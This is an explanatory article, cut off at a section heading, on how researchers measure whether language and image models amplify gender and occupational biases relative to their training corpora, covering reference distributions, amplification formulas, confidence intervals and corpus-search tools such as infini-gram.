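# Measuring whether language models exaggerate the biases in their training text

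## What it means for a model to exceed its training text

Language models learn from large collections of human writing and pick up its links between social groups and jobs, traits or events. Bias amplification means that a model's links are stronger than those in the text it learned from. For example, if 25% of the engineers in a model's training data are women but only 10% of the engineers in its output are, the model has exaggerated the skew. It would have reproduced the skew if the output figure were also 25%. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, reported the 25% and 10% figures for an image generator, but traced most of such gaps to differences between the training captions and the test prompts. Differences like these make amplification harder to measure than its definition suggests. Most of the evidence concerns gender and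 occupation, and most of it is in English.

### How a model learns an association

A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. For a large model, the corpus contains billions or trillions of words, many of them from the web. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability, and repeats the process with the next stretch.

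If "the engineer said that" is followed by "he" three times as often as "she" in the training text, the best-fitting predictions give "he" three times the probability of "she". Training a model to predict the text therefore pushes it to match those proportions, so any exaggeration needs an explanation.

An association is how strongly a group (such as women) is linked with a concept (such as engineer) in a text or a model. Researchers usually estimate it in a text from co-occurrence, the appearance of two words within the same stretch of text, such as a sentence. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) uses passages of three sentences. A passage that mentions a profession counts towards women if it contains a word from a list of female words and none from a list of male words. A common way to measure an association in a model is to ask many times for a story or picture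 of an engineer, without naming a gender, and count how many of the engineers are women.

That count depends on which version of the model a researcher tests. Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents three stages of base training, followed by fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

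The count also depends on decoding, the rule that turns a model's word probabilities into text. For example, a model might assign a 75% probability to "he" and 25% to "she" when referring to an engineer. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities preserves that split in the output, but always choosing the most likely word makes every engineer "he".

### Bias relative to what

Bommasani and Liang define social bias as the divergence between the associations a researcher observes and a set of reference associations. By this definition, a translation model that exactly copies the patterns in its training data is not biased relative to the data, but it may be biased relative to society if the data already differed from society. They object that most measures in the field omit the reference and present bias as an absolute quantity. In practice, the unstated reference is usually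 equal shares.

The definition lets a developer look for a reference under which the model appears unbiased, which arguably makes bias too easy to escape. But the developer has to state which reference they chose, so other people can dispute it. Bommasani and Liang count it as a merit that people with different values can use the same measure.

A comparison's reference distribution is the set of shares that count as "no bias" or "no change." Bommasani and Liang mention three possible references: an ideal such as equal association, the social status quo, and a technical contrast such as the training data. The status quo is worth splitting into statistics about people and what people believe or report about themselves, because the two often disagree.

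| Reference distribution | Question | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (equal shares, 50% each for two groups) | Do the groups appear equally often? | No data needed |
| Real-world statistics | Does the output give a false picture of who does the job? | Census or labour data for one country and year |
| People's judgments or self-reports | Are the model's stereotypes stronger than people's beliefs, or than the differences they report? | Surveys and questionnaires |
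| Training corpus | Did anything between the corpus and the output strengthen the skew? | Counts in the corpus itself |

In the strict sense, a model amplifies a bias when its association is further from parity than the association in its training corpus, and in the same direction. Showing this requires comparing the model with that corpus.

The references can differ widely. Librarians are stereotyped as female in the United States, but Bommasani and Liang found that the librarians in English Wikipedia lean male. They attribute this to Wikipedia's focus on high-ranking posts that men have historically filled. A model that learned only from Wikipedia and wrote mostly about male librarians would match its training text while misrepresenting the profession.

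In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) placed 685 occupations on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The average was 0.15 in Google Images, 0.08 in US labour statistics and zero in text from Google News. The news figure deserves the least weight because it comes from a statistical model of word co-occurrence, rescaled to fit, while the other two are based on counts of people. An image generator that averaged 0.15 on these occupations would match Google Images but show a higher proportion of men than the US workforce has.

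### Two audits that use other references

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) used labour statistics as the reference. Each of the 13 commercial image generators received 75 prompts for a person at work with no gender named: 25 for stereotypically male jobs, 25 for stereotypically female jobs and 25 for jobs with neither stereotype. An automated judge labelled the 965 resulting images and agreed with a human rater on 135 of the 140 images that both examined.

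Men appeared in 93.0% of the images for male-stereotyped jobs but held 81.1% of those jobs in the United States. The gap was wider for neutral jobs, where men appeared in 68.3% of the images and made up 49.8% of the workforce. Contreras writes that the generators underrepresented men in female-stereotyped jobs, but on average men made up 22.5% of those images, compared with 17.0% of the workforce. The images were therefore slightly closer to parity than the labour market, though the difference was not statistically significant. So only the male-stereotyped jobs support the claim that these models exaggerate occupational stereotypes.

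The choice of reference also affects which generator looks best. Amazon's Nova Canvas came closest to parity, with men in 64% of its images for male-stereotyped jobs. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed men in 88%, which is further from parity but closer to the American workforce. The workforce figures are somewhat uncertain, since Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median. Contreras also works for the company whose software wrote the prompts and scored the images.

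The paper uses the word "amplify", but it does not show that the models amplify bias in their training data. Contreras used the models through their makers' public interfaces and never compared their output with the images they had learned from. If those images showed men in 95% of male-stereotyped jobs, the models' 93.0% would be a slight reduction in bias. A figure that high is plausible, because Google Images is much more male than the workforce. Some of the result may not come from learned associations. Contreras thinks the generators most likely differ because some makers rewrite prompts or filter outputs.

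*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E drew women 65% of the time for "an AI Researcher", though women make up about 26% of the field. OpenAI has disclosed too little about DALL-E to show whether its training data or its design produced the difference.

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers with people's descriptions of themselves. The researchers put six models in the role of a hiring manager who has just hired "Candidate A", gave them only the candidate's sex, and had them fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire on the candidate's behalf. They ran this in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, 400 times for each combination of model, language and sex. The human data came from published results for the same questionnaire in 48 countries.

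The gender gaps in human and model scores are both measured as Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores for women and men divided by the typical spread of scores. On emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, Korean women rate themselves higher than Korean men do, with a d of 0.41. Claude, prompted in Korean, produced a d of 2.04, five times as large. Across all 24 pairings of model and language, d ranged from 0.06 to 2.04, a span about two and a half times as wide as that of the 48 countries. Ten pairings fell below 0.41, which was the lowest value for any country, and all ten came from the three models built mainly for East Asian use.

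Choi and colleagues note that guessing about a stranger and describing oneself are different psychological phenomena, so "five times" compares only magnitudes. Even that comparison is difficult, because the human spread is variation among people, while the model's spread is variation among repeated runs of one program. A model that answers almost identically every time can reach a high d from a modest difference in scores.

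The audit also does not show that Claude exceeded its training text. The makers of the six models have not published their training data, and self-reports don't show what a corpus contains. Korean fiction and advertising may well link women with emotion far more strongly than Korean women's own answers do, so Claude could have a d of 2.04 simply by reproducing its training text. Choi and colleagues list three explanations they cannot rule out: the make-up of the training data, post-training done mostly in English, and associations learned in English that carry over into other languages. If the last is right, the result would depend on which part of the corpus is used for comparison, because the model could exceed its Korean text while matching its training text as a whole.

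### Whether to change the data or the training

The distinction matters most to developers who want to fix a model. If a skewed model matches its corpus, the skew comes from the data, and the obvious remedy is to add, remove or reweight text. If the model exceeds its corpus, better-balanced text may help but won't remove whatever strengthened the association, so developers also have to examine the training procedure, post-training or decoding. They cannot tell these cases apart by comparing the model's output with labour statistics.

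*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows one version of the open model Olmo 3 from the base model through its three post-training stages. At each stage, the model wrote stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify gender. The odds that a worker was a woman rose to 2.31 times those of the base model after fine-tuning, then to 2.77 and 3.14 times after the next two stages. An odds ratio of 3.14 would turn an even split into about 76% women. The stereotypes still persisted, and carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

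Gadhia and colleagues then checked the fine-tuning data. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male, and neither count explains the shift. Balancing pronouns in that dataset would therefore probably not correct it.

Gadhia and colleagues counted gender only in the fine-tuning data, not in the data for the two later stages. Part of the first jump may come from the test itself, because the base model continued a first-person opening while the later versions followed an instruction to write a story. The comparison starts from the base model, so it doesn't show whether that model already exceeded its own corpus. Gadhia and colleagues also compared the results with US labour data, which they call a reference point, not a target for models to match.

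A model that only reproduces its corpus can still do harm. In an experiment from Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study, 423 Americans searched Google for occupations or for unrelated things, then rated which gender they associated with various jobs. People who had searched for pictures of the jobs gave slightly more gendered ratings than people who had searched for news text about them, a difference of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The pictures were already on the web, so this effect did not depend on a generative model exaggerating them.

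Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found a similar problem with age. Online images and text present women as younger than men, although the US census shows no systematic age gap in the workforce. They had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés under comparable male and female names. The women were 1.6 years younger on average and had almost a year less relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, older applicants did better, and age helped men more than women. Young men were also at a disadvantage, since ChatGPT scored them below young women. The experiment does not show whether ChatGPT strengthened the association in its training text or passed it on unchanged, but an older woman who scores below a man of the same age is equally disadvantaged in both cases.

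## How amplification is calculated

Researchers calculate bias amplification by subtracting the strength of an association in the training corpus from its strength in the model's output. They differ over whether to compare shares or odds, whether to keep the sign of each change, and whether to adjust for how often each group appears overall. These choices can change the size of a result or reverse it.

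### The original formula

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure for systems that label photographs. The systems named an activity or object in each photograph, along with the gender of the person shown. The bias score is a group's share of the people who appear with that activity or object:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

In this formula, o is the activity or object, g is the group, c(o, g) is the number of photographs with both labels, and Σ adds up the counts for every group g′. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs, so b(cooking, woman) was 0.66. In the trained system's predictions it was 0.84, an amplification of 0.18.

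To summarise a whole system, Zhao and colleagues averaged these changes. With b₁ for the score in the training data and b₂ for the score in the predictions, the formula is:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b₂(o, g) − b₁(o, g)], over all pairs with b₁(o, g) > 1/|G|

|O| is the number of activities or objects and |G| the number of groups. With two groups, the condition means that the formula follows whichever group held the majority in the training data. The mean was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects. Only 45.75% of the activities became more skewed, so a positive mean does not imply that most associations grew.

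The formula assumes that the test photographs resemble the training photographs, which is reasonable when both come from one collection. Researchers usually write the prompts used to test a language model, so they need to check separately whether the prompts resemble the training text.

### Distance from parity and signed change

Seshadri and colleagues used a version that suits generated pictures and works equally well for generated text. For one occupation, T is the percentage of women in the training examples and G is the percentage in the model's output:

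amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The vertical bars mean absolute value, so each term is a distance from parity. For the engineers who were 25% women in the training text and 10% in the output, the result is 40 − 25, or 15 points. A negative result means the output is closer to parity than the training text. The simpler signed difference, G − T, shows whether the model shifted towards women or men.

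The two measures can give very different pictures of the same model. Suppose a researcher has figures for four occupations:

| Occupation | Women in corpus | Women in output | Signed change | Change in distance from parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | −10 | +10 |
| B | 70% | 80% | +10 | +10 |
| C | 48% | 55% | +7 | +3 |
| D | 2% | 1% | −1 | +1 |
| Mean | 37.5% | 39% | +1.5 | +6 |

A became more male and B became more female. These changes partly cancel when averaged, so the mean signed change is only +1.5 points, which suggests a model that slightly favours women. The mean change in distance from parity is +6 points and reflects both changes, because it ignores their direction.

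For occupation C, the corpus leaned slightly male but the output leans female. Its distance from parity grew by 3 points, but this is not amplification in the strict sense, which requires the bias to keep the same direction. Seshadri and colleagues drop occupations that switch direction, which here raises the mean to +7. The 2017 formula keeps C and measures the change in the male share, which fell from 52% to 45%, so C counts as −7 and the mean is +3.5. Dropping a few such occupations is harmless, but if a model reversed half of its occupations, the mean would describe only the other half. A study that drops occupations should report how many it dropped.

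Cancellation can also affect the 2017 formula. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) trained classifiers on images of handwritten digits, with white corner pixels standing in for attributes such as objects. In one classifier, changes of +0.61 and −0.60 produced an overall score of about zero. To prevent cancellation, they average the absolute size of every change, which gives 7 points for the four occupations. The ideal score is then clearly zero. But a model that moved every occupation towards parity by the same amounts would also score 7, so the score measures the size of the changes, whether or not they amplify bias.

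Zhao, Andrews and Xiang also scored combinations of attributes. In imSitu, a collection of labelled photographs, people unloading things are mostly men and so are people indoors, but people unloading things indoors are mostly women. In another of their digit experiments, each attribute was evenly split between the groups, but one pair of attributes had a score of 0.80 in training and 0.99 in the predictions. Formulas that examined one attribute at a time gave an amplification of zero. A count of women among engineers could miss a model that exaggerates the link between women and engineers who work part-time.

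### Percentage points and odds

In occupation D, the share of men rose by only one percentage point, but the odds that a worker is a man doubled, from 49:1 to 99:1. In occupation A, the odds rose from 2.3:1 to 4:1, a factor of 1.7. Measured by odds, D shows the strongest amplification of the four occupations, although it shows the weakest in percentage points.

An occupation that is 2% women can move at most two percentage points further from parity, so an average in points gives little weight to the most skewed jobs. A change measured in odds has no such limit. In occupation D, the drop from 2% to 1% women is only one point, but it roughly halves the odds. A set of 1,000 stories about the occupation would include about 10 women instead of 20, which is arguably a large change for anyone looking for them.

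*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure based on ratios. It defines a number ε (epsilon) such that no group's chance of an outcome is more than e^ε times another group's, where e is about 2.718. If ε₁ is the smallest value that fits the data and ε₂ is the smallest that fits the model, amplification is ε₂ − ε₁. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, a 2019 paper on the same measure, describes e^(ε₂ − ε₁) as the factor by which bias has grown. If women and men are equally common overall in the corpus and in the output, that factor is about 2 for occupation D.

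Because ε is set by the worst case, D alone would determine the score for all four occupations. Ratios are also unusable when a count is zero and unstable when counts are small. Foulds and colleagues describe the difference between the two epsilons as a "more politically conservative" measure than ε₂ alone, since it is not meant to correct unfairness already in the data. The same is true of every formula that uses the training corpus as its baseline.

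### A general scheme

Bommasani and Liang break the calculation into three steps, which work for any number of groups:

1. Measure the strength of association between the concept and each group, for example by counting passages.
2. Normalise the results so that they add up to 1, which turns them into shares.
3. Calculate the distance between those shares and a reference distribution.

By default, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. With two groups and equal shares as the reference, it simplifies to (x − y)/(x + y), where x is the larger association and y the smaller. Occupation A scores 0.4 in the corpus and 0.6 in the output. The 0.2 increase is the same 10-point change as before, counted once for women and once for men.

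To detect amplification, the researcher has to measure how far both the corpus and the model's output are from parity, then subtract one distance from the other. Measuring the output's distance from the corpus alone doesn't show whether the model moved towards parity or away from it. The output for occupation A is 0.2 from the corpus, but the output of a model that wrote about 40% women would also be 0.2 from the corpus, even though that model had moved towards parity.

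The strength of association must also be measured the same way in the corpus and the model. Bommasani and Liang measured the gender association of carpenters in English Wikipedia in several ways, on a scale where −0.5 is entirely male. Human readers' judgments gave −0.5 and automatic word counts gave −0.368. A method based on the numerical representations inside BERT, an older language model, gave −0.02. A researcher who used word counts for a corpus and the BERT-based method for a model would conclude that almost all the bias had disappeared, even though only the measuring method had changed.

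### Base rates and the direction of prediction

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that the 2017 formula can give misleading results when a corpus mentions men far more often than women overall. In an example adapted from the paper, a dataset has 90 men, 30 of whom paint, and 30 women, 20 of whom paint. Men are 60% of the painters, so the formula treats painting as male, even though only a third of the men paint, compared with two-thirds of the women. A model that labelled every woman a painter and no man a painter would greatly exaggerate that pattern, yet it would score −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

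The same thing happened in COCO, the photograph collection that Zhao and colleagues used for objects. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, but ovens were less common in photographs of men than in those of women. When the trained model linked ovens more strongly with women, the formula gave a reduction in bias of 0.10.

The directional metric corrects for this by asking whether a group and a task occur together more often than they would if they were independent. It also separates two kinds of prediction. In the notation below, A is the group, T is now the task (or occupation), and a hat marks a model's prediction:

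- From group to task: Δ = P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A)
- From task to group: Δ = P(Â | T) − P(A | T)

P(T | A) is the probability of the task given the group. The score is the average of Δ over all pairs of group and task, with the sign reversed for pairs that occur together no more often than chance. In the painting example, the score is +0.33 from group to task and zero from task to group, because the model identified everyone's gender correctly.

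For a language model, completing "She works as a" tests the direction from group to occupation, and completing "The engineer said that" tests the reverse. Separating the two directions helps to locate a fault. Zhao and colleagues found that men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% to 83% in a model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky separated the directions and found that the model predicted keyboards less often than it should have in photographs of men. But it predicted a man in 78% of the photographs with keyboards, compared with a true figure of 70%. The problem came from how the model recognised gender, so better detection of keyboards would not have fixed it.

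That model also predicted men too often overall, in 75.6% of photographs instead of 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the cut-off for predicting "man" to correct the overall rate, amplification under the 2017 formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001. So most of the measured amplification on COCO came from a general tendency to predict men, not from stronger links between men and particular objects. Anyone testing a language model can similarly compare the overall share of men in its output with the share in the corpus.

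Allowing for base rates changes the result for occupation C. Suppose women are 40% of all the people the corpus mentions. At 48%, C then leans female relative to the corpus, and the rise to 55% counts as 7 points of amplification. Measured against parity, the same rise is a reversal, from leaning male to leaning female. The parity comparison measures the mix of people a reader encounters, while the base-rate comparison measures the link between a group and a job. A study can reasonably use either, but it should not switch between them.

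Filling in a blank in a sentence has no correct answer, so the researcher must choose a baseline for measuring amplification. Wang and Russakovsky used FitBERT, a tool that fills blanks using BERT, to predict pronouns from occupations, and scored the same outputs against several baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against equal shares of "he" and "she", 0.037 against co-occurrence in English Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. Only the Wikipedia baseline comes from text BERT was trained on, and Wikipedia was just one part of that text. The margin of error on the Wikipedia result was 0.031, so the evidence for amplification was weak.

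Some authors use "bias amplification" for a different comparison. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) applies the term to changes in a model's bias scores as the model trains repeatedly on synthetic text. Two studies that both report bias amplification may therefore have subtracted different quantities.

### Balanced data and predictability

If women and men are equally common in every occupation in the training data, the 2017 formula and the directional metric both give zero whatever the model does, because there is no initial imbalance to amplify. The distance-from-parity formula would detect a move from 50% to 55%, but it measures only the share of women. A model can still rely on gender through details that nobody labelled. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of cooking photographs that show equal numbers of women and men, but where mostly the women wear hairnets.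 A model trained on them may learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, addressed this problem by measuring how easily a second program can guess a person's gender. They call this program an attacker. Dataset leakage, λD, is the percentage of people whose gender the attacker guesses correctly from the true labels, such as "cooking". Model leakage, λM, is the percentage it guesses correctly from the model's predictions. Leakage amplification is the difference:

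Δ = λM(a) − λD(a)

The *a* stands for the model's accuracy. Mistakes make labels less informative, so Wang and colleagues randomly corrupt the true labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. Without that step, a model could appear less biased because it made more errors.

They balanced imSitu so that each activity had equal numbers of women and men. The attacker then guessed gender correctly 53.2% of the time from the corrupted labels, barely better than chance, but 74.8% of the time from the model's output. This amplification of 21.6 points was close to the 20.5 points they measured on the unbalanced data. They suggest that models use unlabelled clues, such as children, who appear more often with women.

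The comparison was not quite equal, because the attacker received only yes-or-no labels from the dataset but raw numerical scores from the model. The scores contain more information, including how strongly the model predicted each activity, which may account for some of the gap.

For the four occupations, the best attacker always guesses the occupation's majority gender. If the occupations are equally common, it is right 72.5% of the time in the corpus (the average of 70, 70, 52 and 98) and 78.5% of the time in the output. Leakage amplification is the difference, 6 points, which equals the mean change in distance from parity. A weakness of this measure is that the attacker is trained separately on the corpus and the output, so it does equally well whether the model exaggerates a stereotype or reverses it.

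Directional Predictability Amplification, or DPA, is Tokas and colleagues' attempt to combine this approach with the directional one. One attacker predicts the task from the group and another predicts the group from the task. If ΨD is the attacker's performance on the dataset and ΨM its performance on the model, then for each direction:

DPA = (ΨM − ΨD) / (ΨM + ΨD)

The result falls between −1 and 1. For predicting gender from the four occupations, it is 6/151, or about 0.04. Dividing by the sum makes a given increase count for more when the original bias was small. Tokas and colleagues argue that a rise from 0 to 0.05 is more worrying than a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and the formula gives 1 for the first and about 0.03 for the second.

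That contrast depends on a performance score that is zero when there is no bias. With two equally common groups, however, an attacker that learns nothing still has an accuracy of 0.50, so a rise to 0.55 gives a DPA of only 0.05. Researchers who use accuracy should first subtract the level expected by chance.

In one direct test of DPA, Tokas and colleagues progressively masked the people in COCO photographs, which forced the model to infer gender from nearby objects. On a balanced set of 6,156 photographs, DPA was the only metric compared that correctly tracked the growing bias. A similar test for text could remove names and pronouns from stories and have an attacker predict each character's gender. This might reveal stereotypes that counting women would miss.

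### Why correlation does not settle the question

A high correlation between the corpus and the model shows that they order occupations similarly, but not how far apart the model's percentages are. Across the four occupations, the correlation is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, yet the model's percentages are on average 6 points further from parity than the corpus's. A model that halved every occupation's distance from parity would give 40%, 60%, 49% and 26% women. Its correlation with the corpus would be exactly 1, even though its percentages would be on average 11 points closer to parity.

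The same problem arises when researchers compare people's ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.94, even though one rater overestimates low values and underestimates high ones relative to the other. A language model that pulled every occupation towards parity would produce the same pattern.

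The slope of a line fitted to the data seems more useful. If G = 50 + k(T − 50), with T again the percentage of women in the corpus, then k above 1 means amplification and k between 0 and 1 means reduction. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, used a slope to compare generated text with training text. They scored each word by how much more it occurs near female words than near male ones:

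bias(w) = log [P(w | f) / P(w | m)]

Here w is the word, and f and m are sets of female and male words. The score is related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would if independent. Bordia and Bowman then fitted a line predicting each word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. When they counted co-occurrences within ten words on either side, the slopes were 0.40 for the Penn Treebank (which includes news articles), 0.29 for Wikipedia text and 0.22 for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The models were small recurrent networks, which predate today's language models.

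A fitted slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so a slope of 0.40 does not mean that bias fell by 60%. In the Penn Treebank experiment, the scores had a spread of 1.00 in the training text and 0.91 in the generated text, so a slope of 0.40 implies a correlation of only about 0.44. The average absolute score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. The generated text was almost as gendered overall, but often in different words. Random error in the word counts also flattens a slope, so noise alone can produce a low value.

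Plotting each occupation's change against its share of women in the corpus is more informative. If the model writes about more men across all occupations, the points will lie at roughly the same level below zero. If it amplifies the corpus's bias, male-leaning occupations will fall below zero and female-leaning ones will rise above it.

### Putting an interval on the difference

Both percentages in a comparison are usually estimates. Seshadri and colleagues, for instance, sampled 500 training examples per occupation and generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. If the two samples are independent, their sampling variances add, so the standard error of the difference is:

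SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the corpus sample and the output, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people counted. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. With 500 people counted in both the corpus sample and the output, the 10-point fall in occupation A has an interval of about 5 to 15 points. A researcher who counts every relevant passage in the corpus can leave out the first term, but the count will still include mistakes in identifying gender.

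The simple formula is less reliable for shares near 0% or 100%. Robert Newcombe's method calculates a separate interval for each share, using a formula that is more reliable at these extremes, and then combines the two. *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* reports that Newcombe compared eleven methods and found that this one captured the true difference more reliably than the simple ones. In occupation D, women are 10 of 500 people in the corpus and 5 of 500 in the output. The method gives a range for the change in their share from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.6, so the apparent doubling of the odds could be due to chance.

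The confidence intervals for two shares can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap can't replace calculating that interval. With 500 people in each sample, for example, the intervals for shares of 30% and 24% overlap, but Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points.

These calculations treat every observation as independent, which is often wrong. A biography may refer to the same woman dozens of times, and 100 stories from one prompt may resemble one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. A common alternative is the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly redraws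 the data at random and recalculates the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) redraws whole questions, not individual paraphrases. For amplification, the equivalent is to redraw whole documents on the corpus side and whole prompts on the model side.

Measuring distance from parity drops the sign, which turns random error into apparent bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that measures based on absolute differences between groups are too high on average when the underlying figures are noisy. Suppose an occupation is exactly 50% women in both the corpus and the model. The share of women in a sample of 100 stories will differ from 50% by about 4 points on average, while the share in a sample of 10,000 passages will differ by about 0.4. The formula would then give about 3.6 points of amplification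 where there is none. Equal sample sizes remove this error when the true shares are equal.

An ordinary bootstrap does not correct for sampling noise, because resampling the data adds more noise. Lum and colleagues devised a correction that subtracts both sources of noise from a measure of how much results vary between groups. With this correction, differences that had appeared statistically significant on a standard income dataset no longer were.

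An average over four occupations may not hold for others. The four changes in distance from parity were 10, 10, 3 and 1 points. If the four were a random sample of all occupations, the 95% interval for the average would run from −1.5 to +13.5 points. Even perfect measurements of these four would not narrow that interval, so the researcher would need to test more occupations.

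## Building the reference distribution from a training corpus

To find the share of women among the engineers in a training corpus, a researcher has to obtain the text, find the passages about engineers, decide which ones link engineers with women or men, and calculate the share from the counts. The choices made at each step can change the result by several percentage points. The rule for deciding which passages link engineers with a gender can by itself make a model appear to amplify bias.

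### Obtaining the corpus

Few developers publish their training text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines what developers had disclosed by August 2026 about the base training of 41 models or groups of models. For 27, the developers had released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but little of the material used to produce them. For the other 14, they had also released the training code and enough data or documentation to reproduce the corpus. The second group includes Olmo 3, K2 V2, Marin 32B and the Swiss model Apertus.

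A newer version of Apertus, version 1.5, came out in October 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that anyone can download all of its training datasets, including those for post-training. The first Apertus models learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For version 1.5, the developers trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion more and the larger one on about 2 trillion, including images and audio. A reference distribution for Apertus 1.5 therefore has to combine the old and new text, and it may differ between the two model sizes.

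Xu and colleagues write that fully open models are increasingly rare and less capable than models with open weights alone. The most capable models are available only through their makers' interfaces. Amplification measured in Apertus or Olmo may therefore not carry over to the models most people use.

### Searching trillions of words

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of tools for counting and searching text and applies them to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The counting tool goes through every document, so a researcher can program it with any rule, such as counting the sentences that contain both an occupation and a gendered word. The counts are exact when the list of things to count fits in memory, as a few hundred occupations and two genders easily would. For longer lists, such as every ten-word sequence in a corpus, the tool saves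 memory by approximating the counts.

The search tool is faster because it uses an index of which documents contain each word. It can count the documents that contain both "engineer" and "she", but the two words may be far apart. The longest document in The Pile, one of the ten corpora, is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens. It certainly mentions both genders and probably most occupations, so a document count would probably link most occupations to both genders.

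The program in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase such as "the engineer said" are then next to each other in the index, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens.

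Exact phrase counts work well for testing a model's next-word probabilities. Dividing the count of "the engineer said that she" by the count of "the engineer said that" gives the probability of "she" after that phrase in the corpus. A language model also assigns a probability to "she" after the same phrase, so the two can be compared directly. But any one phrase covers only a tiny fraction of what a corpus contains about engineers.

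Co-occurrence is harder to count this way. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation describes queries that join phrases with AND or OR. By default, the phrases must be within 100 tokens of each other, regardless of where sentences end. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the count from a random subset of 50,000 documents. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero for ordinary word pairs such as "birds" and "oil". "She" has more than 50,000 matches in any large corpus, so its co-occurrence counts are estimates. The documentation also describes no NOT operator, so a researcher can't directly request passages that contain a female word and no male one.

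A practical compromise is to use infini-gram to find the passages about an occupation, retrieve the documents, and apply the counting rule in a separate program. The public service has indexes for several corpora, including the full training data of Olmo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, but its documentation lists none for Olmo 3. To search Olmo 3's training data, researchers would have to build an index or process the files themselves.

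*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to its training text. It uses infini-gram to find stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten snippets for each. This could show that a model had copied a story about an engineer, but it can't supply a reference distribution. Ten snippets are too few to estimate a share, and the filter removes the common wording in which most associations appear. Liu, Blanton and colleagues also caution against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

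Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. In passages of more than 15 tokens, the new names split the text into short, common fragments, and the true source no longer ranked first. A story that kept a stereotype but changed the characters' names would probably be just as hard to trace.

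### Sampling passages

A program can apply a simple rule to every match, but people can read only a sample. If women are 25% of the engineers in a corpus, a random sample of 500 passages will usually give an estimate within 4 percentage points of that, and a sample of 2,000 within 2.

The sample has to be random. The top results from a search engine are not a random sample, because search engines often list the closest matches first. For "engineer", these might be job advertisements that repeat the word many times. Finding all the matches and drawing at random from those is better than drawing from all documents, which is wasteful because most of them never mention the occupation.

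Sometimes a developer releases only a sample. OpenAI never published the training corpus of GPT-2, its 2019 model, but it released a test set drawn from the same source. Bommasani and Liang used this test set in place of the corpus. That should work well for common occupations, but a sample may contain only a few passages about a rare one.

### Choosing the words

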